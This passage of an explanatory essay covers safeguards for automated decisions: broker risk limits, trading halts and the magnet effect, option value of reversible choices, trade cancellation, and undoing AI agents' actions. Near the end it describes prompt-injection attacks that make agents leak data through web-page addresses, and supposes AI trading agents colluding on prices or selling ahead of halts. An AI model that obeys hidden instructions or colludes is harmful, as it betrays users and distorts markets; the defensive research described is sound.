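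The checks also take time. When the American rule was new, the head of one automated trading firm told a conference that it could create a two-tier market, in which brokers traded faster than their customers, according to Markets Media. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, studied the period after the last part of the rule took effect in November 2011. The checks slowed orders down and drove some strategies that depended on speed out of the market, but trading became cheaper for other investors.

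To see why, suppose a dealer offers to sell a share for $10.01 when good news raises its value to $10.05. A very fast trader can buy at the old price before the dealer changes it, and the dealer loses four cents. Dealers who expect such losses charge everyone a little more. When the checks slowed the fast traders, dealers had more time to update their prices, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found that competition led dealers to pass the whole benefit on to the people who traded with them. This is good evidence that the rule didn't make trading more expensive. However, the benefit came from slowing down fast traders, and a hospital or a lender gains nothing from a delay in itself, so it doesn't follow that limits would have as few drawbacks in other fields.

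Brokers also pay for staff, software and legal advice. In *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, Bashur and Eckert (2021) complain that regulators have explained the rule mainly through enforcement cases, leaving firms to rely on scattered, informal guidance. They put fines under the rule at about $80 million in its first ten years. That is roughly a sixth of what Knight lost in one morning, but it excludes what firms spent on compliance.

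Knight's loss was roughly 170 times what a blocked trade cost Citigroup in 2018. A single firm can't know how many such trades its limit would block for each disaster it prevented. But most genuine orders are far smaller than $4 billion, so a limit at that level should rarely block one. A much tighter limit is harder to justify, because it would block more good trades to prevent smaller losses.

A firm that considers only its own losses may set its limits too high, because other people pay for some of its mistakes. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of the trades while the price moved by over 10%, so some investors paid too much or sold for too little. A broker's limits also cover only the orders it sends. If 50 brokers each sell $100 million of shares at once, each may be within its limits, but the market has to absorb $5 billion of sales unless the exchanges pause trading.

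## Trading halts

When many brokers sell at once, a trading halt, or circuit breaker, can give buyers time to respond. American exchanges have one rule that stops trading across the whole stock market after a large fall, and another that stops trading in a single stock after a sudden move up or down. Both rules depend only on prices, so they work the same way whether the sellers are frightened people or faulty programs.

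### How the American rules work

Market-wide halts depend on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The exchanges compare the index with its previous day's close and apply the thresholds given in the official investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. The last column of the table assumes a previous close of 6,000.

| Fall since the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. | Index level |
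|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt | 5,580 |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt | 5,220 |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day | 4,800 |

For single stocks, the exchanges' Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan sets a band of permitted prices around each stock's average price over the past five minutes. The band extends 5% in each direction for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. Very cheap stocks have wider bands, and the bands for large companies double for the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

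Suppose a large company's shares have been trading at $25, so the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. A faulty program starts selling, and buyers withdraw.

1. Sellers cut their prices until the cheapest shares on offer cost $23.75, the bottom of the band. This starts a 15-second "limit state".
2. During those 15 seconds, people can still buy at $23.75, but nobody can trade below it. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers cancel their orders, trading carries on.
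3. If some of those orders are still there after 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes.
4. Trading then resumes. If the pause falls in the last ten minutes of the day, the stock doesn't reopen, and the exchange tries to arrange a closing trade instead.

The band limits sudden price moves but not slow ones. A stock that lost 1% every five minutes would lose more than half its value in a day without reaching the bottom of its band, because the average price used to set the band would fall too. The market-wide rule instead measures the total fall since the previous day's close, so a 7% fall halts trading whether it is slow or sudden.

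### The crashes of 1987 and 2010

On Black Monday in October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 20%. A presidential commission recommended market-wide halts, and exchanges introduced them in 1988. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, the halts were meant to let people clear their heads. Supporters hoped a pause would stop prices from falling further than they should, though they didn't expect it to reverse the fall.

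Exchanges first set the thresholds in Dow points, so as the index rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to halt trading. They later switched to percentages. Until 2013, the thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow, according to the SEC.

Those thresholds didn't stop the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest the Dow was down about 9%, just short of the first threshold. Futures on the S&P 500, contracts to trade the index at a later date, began to recover after a five-second automatic pause.

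Regulators responded with trading pauses for individual stocks. From June 2010, trading in an S&P 500 stock stopped if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes, and in September the SEC extended the rule to more stocks and some funds, according to *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*. The SEC approved Limit Up-Limit Down as a replacement in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019.

### What a pause is for

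The simplest use of a trading halt is to let people check for mistakes. A broker can find and cancel a faulty order before it does more damage.

A pause also gathers orders that would otherwise arrive at different moments. Many European exchanges hold an auction before they resume trading, and choose the price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose buyers want 1,200 shares at $23, but sellers offer only 400. At $24, buyers want 800 and sellers offer 900. At $24.50, buyers want only 300. The exchange sets the price at $24 because 800 shares can trade, the most of the three prices. A large seller who had sent the same orders a minute earlier might have found hardly any buyers.

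Finally, a pause can interrupt programs that react to each other. If one program sells when a stock has fallen 3%, its sales may push the price down far enough to trigger a second program, and so on. A pause gives people time to switch off one of the programs and bargain hunters time to place orders.

A trading halt doesn't help if the price ought to fall. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, distinguish price moves caused by new information from temporary ones caused by mood or a sudden need for cash. If a company reports a large loss, a halt only delays the new price. It also stops people with good reasons to sell from doing so, such as a fund that has to pay departing investors that afternoon. *Circuit breakers and market runs* points out that authorities may be unable to tell these sellers from people who sell early only because they fear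 a later rush. The paper therefore recommends looser halts when many people are likely to need cash at once.

### Why traders might sell before a halt

The main objection to halts is that they may cause the selling they are supposed to stop. Someone who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. Those sales push prices closer to the threshold that triggers a halt, which gives other people the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

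*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how it can arise even if nobody panics. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) sets out the mechanism with two investors who disagree about how fast dividends will grow. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more shares. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because the optimist can sell some shares whenever the price drops.

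A halt removes that protection. Suppose the optimist has $100, borrows $200 and holds three shares worth $100 each. If the price falls by a third while the market is closed, the optimist loses everything. The investors in the model never accept a risk of ruin, so the optimist has to repay the whole loan before trading stops by selling shares to the pessimist, who will buy them only at a lower price.

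Say the optimist thinks a share is worth $100, the pessimist thinks $98, and the optimist has 90% of the money. In an open market, the price would be about $99.80. Once a halt begins, the price has to be $98, so the halt lowers it by $1.80 without any bad news. The optimist expects this and starts selling earlier, so the price falls faster as it nears the threshold.

In the draft's main example, the market closes for the day after a 5% fall, and share prices would normally vary by about 3% a day. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility (the size of typical price swings) reaches 6% at the 5% threshold, almost twice what it would be without the rule. Three-quarters of the way through, it reaches only 4.5%, because a halt would lock investors in for less time.

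Because the rule itself would make large falls more common, data from before it existed would understate how often trading would halt. If the market fell 5% on one day in 500 before the rule, a 5% threshold would halt trading more than once every 500 days on average. The draft warns that regulators who ignore this could choose a threshold that is much too tight.

Halts also have some benefits in the model. They reduce the chance of the very largest price moves within a day, and they protect people with mistaken beliefs by stopping them from betting further on those beliefs. In the 2024 paper, the overall effect can be good or bad, depending on whether people trade mainly to share risks or mainly to speculate irrationally. But the draft deliberately assumes a market with no other problems, so it leaves out misprints, faulty programs and missing information. These problems are the main reasons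 for having halts, and the model can't show whether preventing them is worth the extra volatility.

### Testing the model on American data

The 2024 paper also tests the model on trades in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020, as Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school. Market-wide halts are too rare to study directly, so the researchers measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment and checked whether trading changed as that distance shrank.

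The results fit the model. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, people traded more, and sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises. However, the market gets close to a threshold only after a large fall that day, and such days tend to be volatile and busy anyway. The accelerating rise in volatility is better evidence for the model than a rise alone, but panic could also produce it.

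A cleaner test would compare similar falls with and without a halt rule. Guillaumie and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Brogaard and Roshak that did this for individual stocks. The SEC had introduced the 2010 pauses for some stocks before others, so the researchers could compare the two groups during the same period. They found no sign of a magnet effect, and extreme price moves became rarer and smaller. They attribute this to traders with private information trading less, because a pause would stop them from using what they knew.

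### Short pauses in Europe

European exchanges use many short pauses in single stocks, which give researchers far more cases. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 of them on two major exchanges. Trading activity, aggressiveness and volatility all gradually declined as the price approached the threshold. If traders had been rushing to get out, trading should have become faster and more aggressive. Before pauses caused by falling prices, the price even began to turn back.

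Clapham found the same pattern whether or not the exchange published its thresholds, and whether high-frequency traders were more or less active. This is fairly strong evidence against a magnet effect in these markets, because if a threshold made traders sell, those who knew it should behave differently from those who didn't.

Guillaumie and colleagues studied 8,896 trading pauses in stocks and exchange-traded funds (ETFs, funds whose shares trade like stocks) on EU exchanges between April and December 2016. They compared the ten minutes before each pause with the ten minutes after it. Prices fluctuated less after the pauses, but the gap between the best buying and selling prices was wider, so trading cost more. The pauses didn't seem to make prices less informative.

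Calmer prices after a pause are weaker evidence for the rule than they seem. A pause happens only after an unusually sharp price move, and prices would often settle after such a move anyway. If the rule had made trading more volatile before the pause, a before-and-after comparison would count the end of that volatility as a benefit of the rule.

The study also excluded pauses that came within ten minutes of another pause in the same stock, because there was too little normal trading between them to measure. Guillaumie and colleagues acknowledge that these pauses are the clearest cases of market stress. After this and other exclusions, 4,250 pauses remained.

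Repeated pauses can be a serious problem. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in fewer than 500 stocks and funds, many of them more than once. This made funds hard to value because some of the shares the funds owned weren't trading. Similarly, in the European data, when a stock's main exchange paused it, trading almost stopped on other exchanges that were still open, because investors were waiting for the main exchange to set a price.

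Many trading pauses at once don't always cause trouble. On 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the EU, European exchanges paused trading more than 1,000 times, compared with about 70 a day the week before. Each exchange applied its own rules, and Guillaumie and colleagues report no market-wide problem.

### Why the findings disagree

Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, found mixed results across the literature. They attribute this to differences between exchanges' rules and to older studies' use of daily prices, which can't show what traders do in the last minutes before a halt. Most studies cover single stocks because market-wide halts are rare.

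The few market-wide halts suggest a pattern. China introduced a market-wide halt rule in January 2016 and withdrew it after four trading days. The 1997 US rule had similar thresholds, and both rules closed the market for the day at the second threshold.

| Date | First threshold | Second threshold | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 27 October 1997 | 4.5%, 30-minute halt | About 7%, market closes | Reached the second threshold in 24 minutes |
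| China, 4 January 2016 | 5%, 15-minute halt | 7%, market closes | Reached the second threshold in 7 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5%, 15-minute halt | 7%, market closes | Closed within 30 minutes of the start of the day |
| United States, 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020 | 7%, 15-minute halt | 13%, 15-minute halt | Never reached the second threshold |

When trading resumed after the first halt in China, investors knew that a further drop of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day. After a first halt in the United States in March 2020, the next halt was six points away and would last only 15 minutes, so investors had much less reason to sell immediately.

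The length of a halt matters because prices can move further during a longer one. If a stock usually moves about 3% in a day, and one minute's move doesn't help to predict the next, it would move about 0.3% in four minutes, 0.6% in 15 minutes and 2.4% in the four hours from noon to the American close. Most of the European exchanges in Guillaumie and colleagues' study paused trading for about four minutes on average. Few people would accept a bad price to avoid the risk of a 0.3% move, so it makes sense that Clapham found no rush.

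Scope probably matters too. An investor who can't sell one bank's shares can sell another's, or sell an index future, but a market-wide halt blocks most of these alternatives. Scope is hard to separate from length because the short pauses in these studies apply to single stocks and the long closures apply to whole markets. Studies from Taiwan, India and Korea, cited by Guillaumie and colleagues, found signs of a magnet effect near price limits on single stocks. Such limits can block trades beyond a set price for the rest of the day, so length may matter more than scope. But those markets also differ from European ones in other ways, such as who trades in them.

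Given Clapham's results, the width of the thresholds seems to matter more than whether they are published, because a 5% fall is less unusual in a volatile market. China set a tighter threshold than America's, but Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the magnet-effect model, told Vereckey that it should have been wider because Chinese share prices normally move more.

Even the Chinese evidence is less clear than the table suggests. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found that volatility and the chance of a price fall in Chinese index futures stayed stable as a halt approached, and only sudden jumps became more likely. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that some stocks were drawn more strongly towards their own price ceilings when a market-wide halt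 was near, but this result comes from a small group of stocks.

The March 2020 halts stopped trading for only an hour in total, a small disruption if they prevented a panic, but nobody knows whether they did. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working as it approached the threshold, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts. Prices never reached the 13% threshold, which is consistent with his view but also with the view that the halts worked.

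### Halts for AI trading agents

AI agents could make sudden market-wide selling more likely if many of them react to the same event in the same way. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed this risk in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*. She says trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. She thinks it is unrealistic to expect a person to be involved in everything agents do, so she asks whether markets need new safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

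She raised this as a question for research, and the Bank has since been more specific about the risks than about the remedy. In late August, its governor, Andrew Bailey, told the G20 group of large economies that the risks from advanced AI would cross national borders (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). This is a problem for any national halt, because agents could keep selling related investments abroad. By October the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance (Claims Journal, 2026, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*).

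In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make it harder to find someone to trade with (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A year earlier, he had told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

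In its November assessment, the committee still describes the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions as limited, but it wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports the results of an October survey of British financial firms. Of the firms that answered the full survey, about 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, not only trading. Traders think agents are a long way from replacing them, according to *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026).

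The Bank is also studying the question in simulated markets, with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes agents based on large language models that act as portfolio managers. The researchers plan to compare them with simpler agents that follow fixed rules. They want to find out what makes agents trade alike, whether this makes a crisis worse, and which interventions change the agents' behaviour. The project was still under way in November 2026, with no published results.

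A 15-minute pause gives people time to think, but agents that had all decided to sell could reach the same decision again within seconds. The pause would then help only if people used it to find and switch off the faulty agents, or if buyers arrived. Agents could also calculate exactly how close the price was to triggering a halt and sell before it got there. Clapham's finding that high-frequency trading made no difference is mildly reassuring here, although the programs involved were much less capable than current agents.

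A switch that stopped only AI agents would require exchanges to know which orders came from agents, and Business Quarter notes that financial institutions still need ways to establish which system started a transaction and on whose authority. If agents were also doing much of the buying, switching them all off could leave human sellers with few buyers.

### What a price trigger can't detect

The cause of a large price move isn't clear from the move alone. In March 2020, the pandemic was a real reason for shares to lose value, and the American market-wide rule halted trading four times. A typing mistake like the one at Citigroup can also push prices down, without any news. If such a mistake lowered the S&P 500 by 4%, the market-wide rule would not halt trading, though single-stock bands might catch part of the fall.

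Collusion of the kind Hall describes might hardly move prices. If trading agents learned to keep the price of a share one cent too high, and people bought 100 million shares a day, they would overpay by $1 million a day. Price bands would not trigger a halt, because the price would never move suddenly. Regulators would need to compare the agents' prices with what competing dealers would have charged.

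Chen thinks regulators should look at more direct signs that a market has stopped working, as well as at prices. Sifat and Mohamad describe an older proposal by the economist Ananth Madhavan to base the trigger for a halt on recent trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices. An exchange could then let trading continue after a 7% fall in the index if the gap stayed at one cent and buyers were still plentiful, but pause it after a 4% fall if the gap widened to 50 cents. Madhavan also suggested switching to auctions instead of stopping trading completely, so that people who needed to sell still could.

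A trigger that combines several measures is harder to predict than the 7% threshold, which anyone can work out before the market opens. It might surprise the dealers a falling market relies on to buy. Guillaumie and colleagues note that uncertainty about how long a halt will last can make such dealers less willing to trade. But a less predictable trigger would also make it harder for sellers to rush to sell before a halt. Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether publishing the details of a halt rule makes markets more stable.

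Even a perfectly timed halt doesn't reverse earlier trades. If the faulty program in the first example drives a stock from $25 to $23.75 and the price returns to $25 after the halt, anyone who sold at $23.75 has still lost $1.25 a share unless the exchange cancels the trade.

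## Decisions that can be undone

An exchange can sometimes cancel the trades that a faulty program made before a halt, though it rarely cancels many of them. An institution that can undo a machine's decisions, or stop using the machine, can accept more risk in using it. In the 1970s, economists writing about wild land began to work out how much the ability to reverse a decision is worth.

### The value of keeping an option open

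*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry from the same year study the choice between developing a piece of land now and waiting. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows how valuable the land would be in its natural state, but people will know more later, for example after botanists study its plants.

A conventional cost-benefit calculation replaces the unknown future value with its average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts did this, himself included. The calculation leaves out one advantage of waiting, which is that a government can make its later choice after it has learned more. The option value measures that advantage:

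*option value = average result of choosing after learning − result of the best choice made before learning*

The value of learning more before deciding can't be negative, because someone who learns more can still make the choice they would have made anyway. But waiting has this value only if the government learns something in the meantime and is still free to act on it.

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) illustrates this with a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Mexico, which might help breeders produce corn that grows back every year. In its partly hypothetical figures, developing the land would bring average future benefits of $3.1 billion, and preserving it $0.8 billion. Preserving the land for now still has an option value of $328 million, so the government should develop it at once only if doing so brings at least $328 million more than preservation in the first period.

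### Trying out a new system

Suppose our lender is considering a new system that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good system would earn the lender $100,000 a year more than the old scorecard, and a bad one would earn $120,000 a year less. The lender plans two years ahead.

If the lender adopts the system permanently, it loses an average of 10 a year, or 20 over the two years. If it can withdraw the system after a year, it still loses an average of 10 in the first year, but it keeps the system for the second only if the system is good. A one-in-two chance of gaining 100 makes the second year worth 50 on average, for a total of +40. If the lender could learn the system's quality without using it, perhaps from another lender's results, it could keep the scorecard for the first year and avoid that year's loss, which would make waiting worth +50.

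The best choice changes if the system is more likely to be good.

| Chance that the system is good | Adopt for good | Adopt, and withdraw if bad | Wait until the quality is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −20 | +40 | +50 |
| 60% | +24 | +72 | +60 |
| 80% | +112 | +136 | +80 |

At 60%, waiting is worth much more than permanent adoption, although a conventional calculation would favour adoption because +24 is better than nothing. At 80%, waiting is worse because it gives up an average gain of 56 in the first year to avoid a 20% chance of losing 120 in the second, and avoiding that risk is worth only 24. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that an irreversible investment should go ahead only when the loss from delay exceeds the value of the information gained. *Quasi-option value* (1987) notes that the option value is always positive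 but the net benefit of waiting may not be.

The last column assumes that people learn just as much whether or not they develop the land, an assumption Fisher and Hanemann call very important. It makes sense for wild plants, since researchers can study what grows in a field without building on it. It is less realistic for an automated system. The lender can test the system on old applications, but may not find out how its staff and customers react until the system is in use. If the lender can learn only through use, it learns nothing by waiting, and at even odds the system is worth trying only if the lender can withdraw it.

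A small trial can give the lender most of the benefit of both approaches. If the lender uses the system for a tenth of its applications in the first year, it loses only 1 on average. If the trial is enough to show whether the system is good, the total is +49. But a smaller trial produces fewer defaults to learn from, so the lender may need more than a year to be sure.

The option value isn't necessarily large. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly. A lender that hasn't measured its error rates should probably do so before trying to estimate the option value.

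### Going back to the old system

Being able to undo one decision is different from being able to return to the old system. Our lender could correct a mistaken refusal in an afternoon but still depend on its new model because the loan officers have left. A broker, by contrast, can reinstall last month's software but can't take back the trades it has already made.

The trial in the example is worth +40 only if going back is free. If the lender would have to hire and train new staff at a cost of 60, the even chance of paying that reduces the trial's value by 30, to +10. At a cost of 80, the trial is worth nothing. Keeping some of the old staff for the first year might cost 15 whether the new system turned out good or bad, but the trial would still be worth +25.

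Keeping the option to return to a manual system is hard because automation often saves money by cutting manual work, as with Robodebt, along with the staff who could run the old system. A manager who keeps those staff in reserve will seem to have wasted money every year that nothing goes wrong.

Staff also need practice to keep their skills. The lender could have a clerk score a random 5% of its 100,000 yearly applications by hand. At twenty files a day, those 5,000 would take about a year. One clerk couldn't replace the model, but could train others. The lender could also compare the clerk's decisions with the model's to see whether the model had started to behave strangely.

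Even if an old system still exists, it may no longer suit current conditions, as Knight Capital's technicians found when they reverted to the firm's old software. An institution that relies on being able to revert should rehearse doing so with current data and staff.

### Cancelling trades

Exchanges cancel trades when the price is so far from normal that it must be a mistake. In the flash crash of May 2010, shares in the brewer Boston Beer fell from $56 to one cent and recovered the same day. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca cancelled trades at least 60% away from the last price before the worst 20 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010). With a starting price of $56, someone who sold at $22 would have got the shares back, but not someone who sold at $23.

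Regulators have since given traders more certainty about which trades will stand. A 2020 version of the rule for trades made away from the exchanges, FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, sets these thresholds for normal trading hours:

| Situation | Distance from the normal price at which FINRA cancels a trade |
|---|---|
| One stock, up to $25 | 10% |
| One stock, over $25 and up to $50 | 5% |
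| One stock, over $50 | 3% |
| 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% |

The "normal price" is usually the price of the last trade before the mistake. FINRA generally has to act within 30 minutes of learning of the trade, and at the latest before trading starts the next day.

The rule makes trades hardest to cancel when a mistake is widespread. If a $60 share sells for $50 by mistake, FINRA cancels the trade when the error is isolated but lets it stand when 20 other stocks are affected. This protects people who have already acted on the trade. Suppose a dealer buys 1,000 shares from a faulty program at $50 and sells them to a pension fund at $51. If FINRA cancels only the purchase, the dealer has sold shares it doesn't own. With thousands of such trades, nobody would know what they owned until the review ended.

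This kind of cancellation can undo very little, as it did with Knight's trades. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, and only those at least 30% away from the opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). One of the six was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares rose from $3.50 to $14.76, as City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported. The cut-off for its shares was $4.68, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012), so a purchase at $4.60 would not have been cancelled.

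Knight had to trade out of its unwanted positions. This restored its holdings, but at a loss the company first estimated at about $440 million, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital blames tech glitch for stock market chaos*.

Cancellation has since become harder to get. FINRA (2022) proposed making its pilot rules permanent and reviewing trades in fewer circumstances. The change took effect immediately and applied to regular trading hours, according to *FINRA Makes Permanent Pilot Program on Clearly Erroneous Transactions*. Narrower review is reasonable if price bands now prevent most trades at absurd prices, but brokers have even less reason to expect their money back.

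### Jail and loan refusals

Courts and lenders can reverse a decision on paper long after an exchange would have refused to, but the person lives with the effects in the meantime. Suppose a clerk's mistake raises Tom's risk score, and the judge sets bail that he can't pay. Three weeks later his lawyer gets the record corrected and the judge releases him, but he has already spent those weeks in jail and may have lost his job.

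The mistake can also create new evidence against him. Suppose Tom pleads guilty to shoplifting so that he can go home without waiting for the correction. The judge sentences him to the three weeks he has already served. The next time police arrest him, the Public Safety Assessment counts that jail sentence against him. Every fact on his form is now correct, so his lawyer has nothing to challenge.

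Something similar could happen to Ben, whom our lender refused because his bank had lost a payment. He borrows $10,000 elsewhere at 25% interest instead of 12%, which costs him about $1,300 more over a year. Correcting his file should bring his score to 130 points, but by the time the lender does so, he has missed a payment on the new loan. That takes off 20 points, leaving him with 110 when he needs 120, so the lender refuses him again.

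Money paid later makes up for only part of this. Australia refunded people's Robodebt payments, but many had gone without the money for years. A right to appeal therefore helps people much more if the institution decides quickly. If the court had reviewed Tom's score the next morning, he would probably have kept his job and had little reason to plead guilty.

### Undoing what an AI agent has done

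Some of the actions an AI agent takes during a task are much easier to undo than others. Suppose an agent organising a conference drafts a programme, books a hotel, and emails the date to 300 people. If its user then changes the date, the agent can easily revise the draft, but cancelling the hotel would cost $200 and all 300 people would need a correction.

The agent can restore the earlier draft of the programme from a saved copy, which is called rollback. It can't erase the hotel booking, but it can cancel it and pay the fee. This is called compensation, a further action that makes up for the first. The agent can also send a correction to the 300 people, though some may already have bought train tickets. The user could have prevented that by requiring the agent to ask before sending anything.

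*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four kinds: those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that can only be compensated for, and those that can be neither reversed nor compensated for. The idea comes from databases, where programmers have long paired each step of a lengthy job with another step that compensates for it if the job fails.

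When a user changes the instructions, Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest booking, message or similar action that conflicts with the new instructions. It returns to the point just before that action and keeps all the earlier work. In 1,008 runs, this produced results about as good as starting again, while wasting roughly a fifteenth as many steps. The tools were simulated and came with labels showing which actions could be undone, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could identify those actions without labels.

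Even the best planner can't unsend an email, which is why Zhai and colleagues argue that a more capable agent wouldn't remove the problem. But a better planner might send fewer wrong emails, or wait to send any until the user has settled the date.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a request for approval is useless after the agent has made a payment or sent a message. They also warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking. They would therefore save requests for actions that are hard to reverse, very uncertain or likely to affect someone other than the user.

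*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a working program that applies these ideas and operates ordinary apps through their screens. Before a rollback, it shows the user which steps it can restore and which it can't. It restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents using the same model had no restore function, and neither restored the earlier state in any of its trials (three for one agent, five for the other). TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the simpler of the two agents.

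In a separate test with 37 people, users trusted TaskVM more than a chat interface even though the results were identical by design. That trust could be a problem if people become less careful because they see an undo button that works two-thirds of the time.

### Sorting tools by how easily they can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn reversibility into a rule for agents. It sorts 536 agent tools into five classes and suggests a policy for each class.

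| Class | Example | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking something up in a database | Act freely | 333 |
| Restorable | Saving a new version of program code | Act, then tell the user | 31 |
| Compensable | Adding a table to a database | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Closing a browser | Ask every time | 39 |
| Irreversible | Sending information to an outsider | Never act without permission | 115 |

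An action counts as restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A sent email is irreversible by this standard, but Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable because the agent can send a correction. The stricter view seems right for an email containing someone's medical records, but is probably too cautious for one that gives the wrong meeting time.

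Waghmare and Sufi then tested a guard based on these classes on 2,158 recorded agent runs. Some of the runs included instructions that an attacker had hidden in material the agent read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

| | Simple rule based on reading and writing | Guard |
|---|---|---|
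| Attacks stopped for approval, out of 29 | 18 | 29 |
| Approvals requested in 1,209 ordinary runs | 1,895 | 1,904 |

The guard caught 11 more attacks than the simple rule, with only nine extra requests. It caught those 11 only because it treated visiting a web page as a way to leak data, since an agent can put a password in the page's address. When Waghmare and Sufi treated these visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 attacks, the same number as the simple rule.

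The small number of extra requests is also less impressive because the simple rule already interrupts people often. Under the guard, 651 (85%) of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent had originally succeeded would have stopped for at least one request. Shi and DiFranzo think this kind of load leads people to approve requests automatically.

The test has other limits. The runs were recordings of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so nobody knows whether a person would have refused the 29 attacks or what the agent would have tried next. The 29 also leave out 18 successful attacks that Waghmare and Sufi couldn't clearly link to a particular action. The classes are uncertain too. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, his ratings matched the original ones only 75 times, and most of his other ratings were stricter.

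Their experiments on recovery may be more useful to someone designing such a system. In one, an agent made a mistake while editing a file, and a colleague then edited the same file. In all eight tests, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. A program that merged the changes kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

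The same action can also be reversible in one place but not another. After closing a browser tab, Waghmare and Sufi could recover text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. They could not recover text from a more elaborate editor in any of the three. An agent that treated closing a tab as safe because the text had been recoverable once would eventually lose someone's work.

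### Noticing in time

An institution can undo a mistake only if someone notices it. In the lender's two-year example, being able to withdraw the system was worth +40 because the lender always found out after a year whether the system was bad. If the lender spotted a bad system only half the time, the trial would be worth +10. If the chance of spotting one were below one in three, the lender would do better not to try the system.

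Lenders and courts don't learn how the people they refused or jailed would have behaved, so a system that is too strict can look successful for years. A lender could check whether its system is too strict by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though it would have to accept some extra defaults.

With agents, the person harmed may not know that a machine was involved. If an agent cancels the wrong passenger's flight, its owner has a record of what happened, but the passenger sees only that the booking is gone. Shi and DiFranzo looked at 63 public documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described how the system recorded its actions. Only two clearly described how to recover from a mistake, and only one clearly described how an affected person could challenge it. Most of the 63 documents were research papers about other things, and one person did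 the main coding of the documents, so the count doesn't show how many real systems lack these functions, but it does suggest that a buyer should ask about them.

### Small steps that add up

A series of reversible steps can have an irreversible result. Reading a customer file changes nothing, and opening a web page usually changes nothing, but an agent that does both can leak the file. This is why Waghmare and Sufi's guard tracks the whole session.

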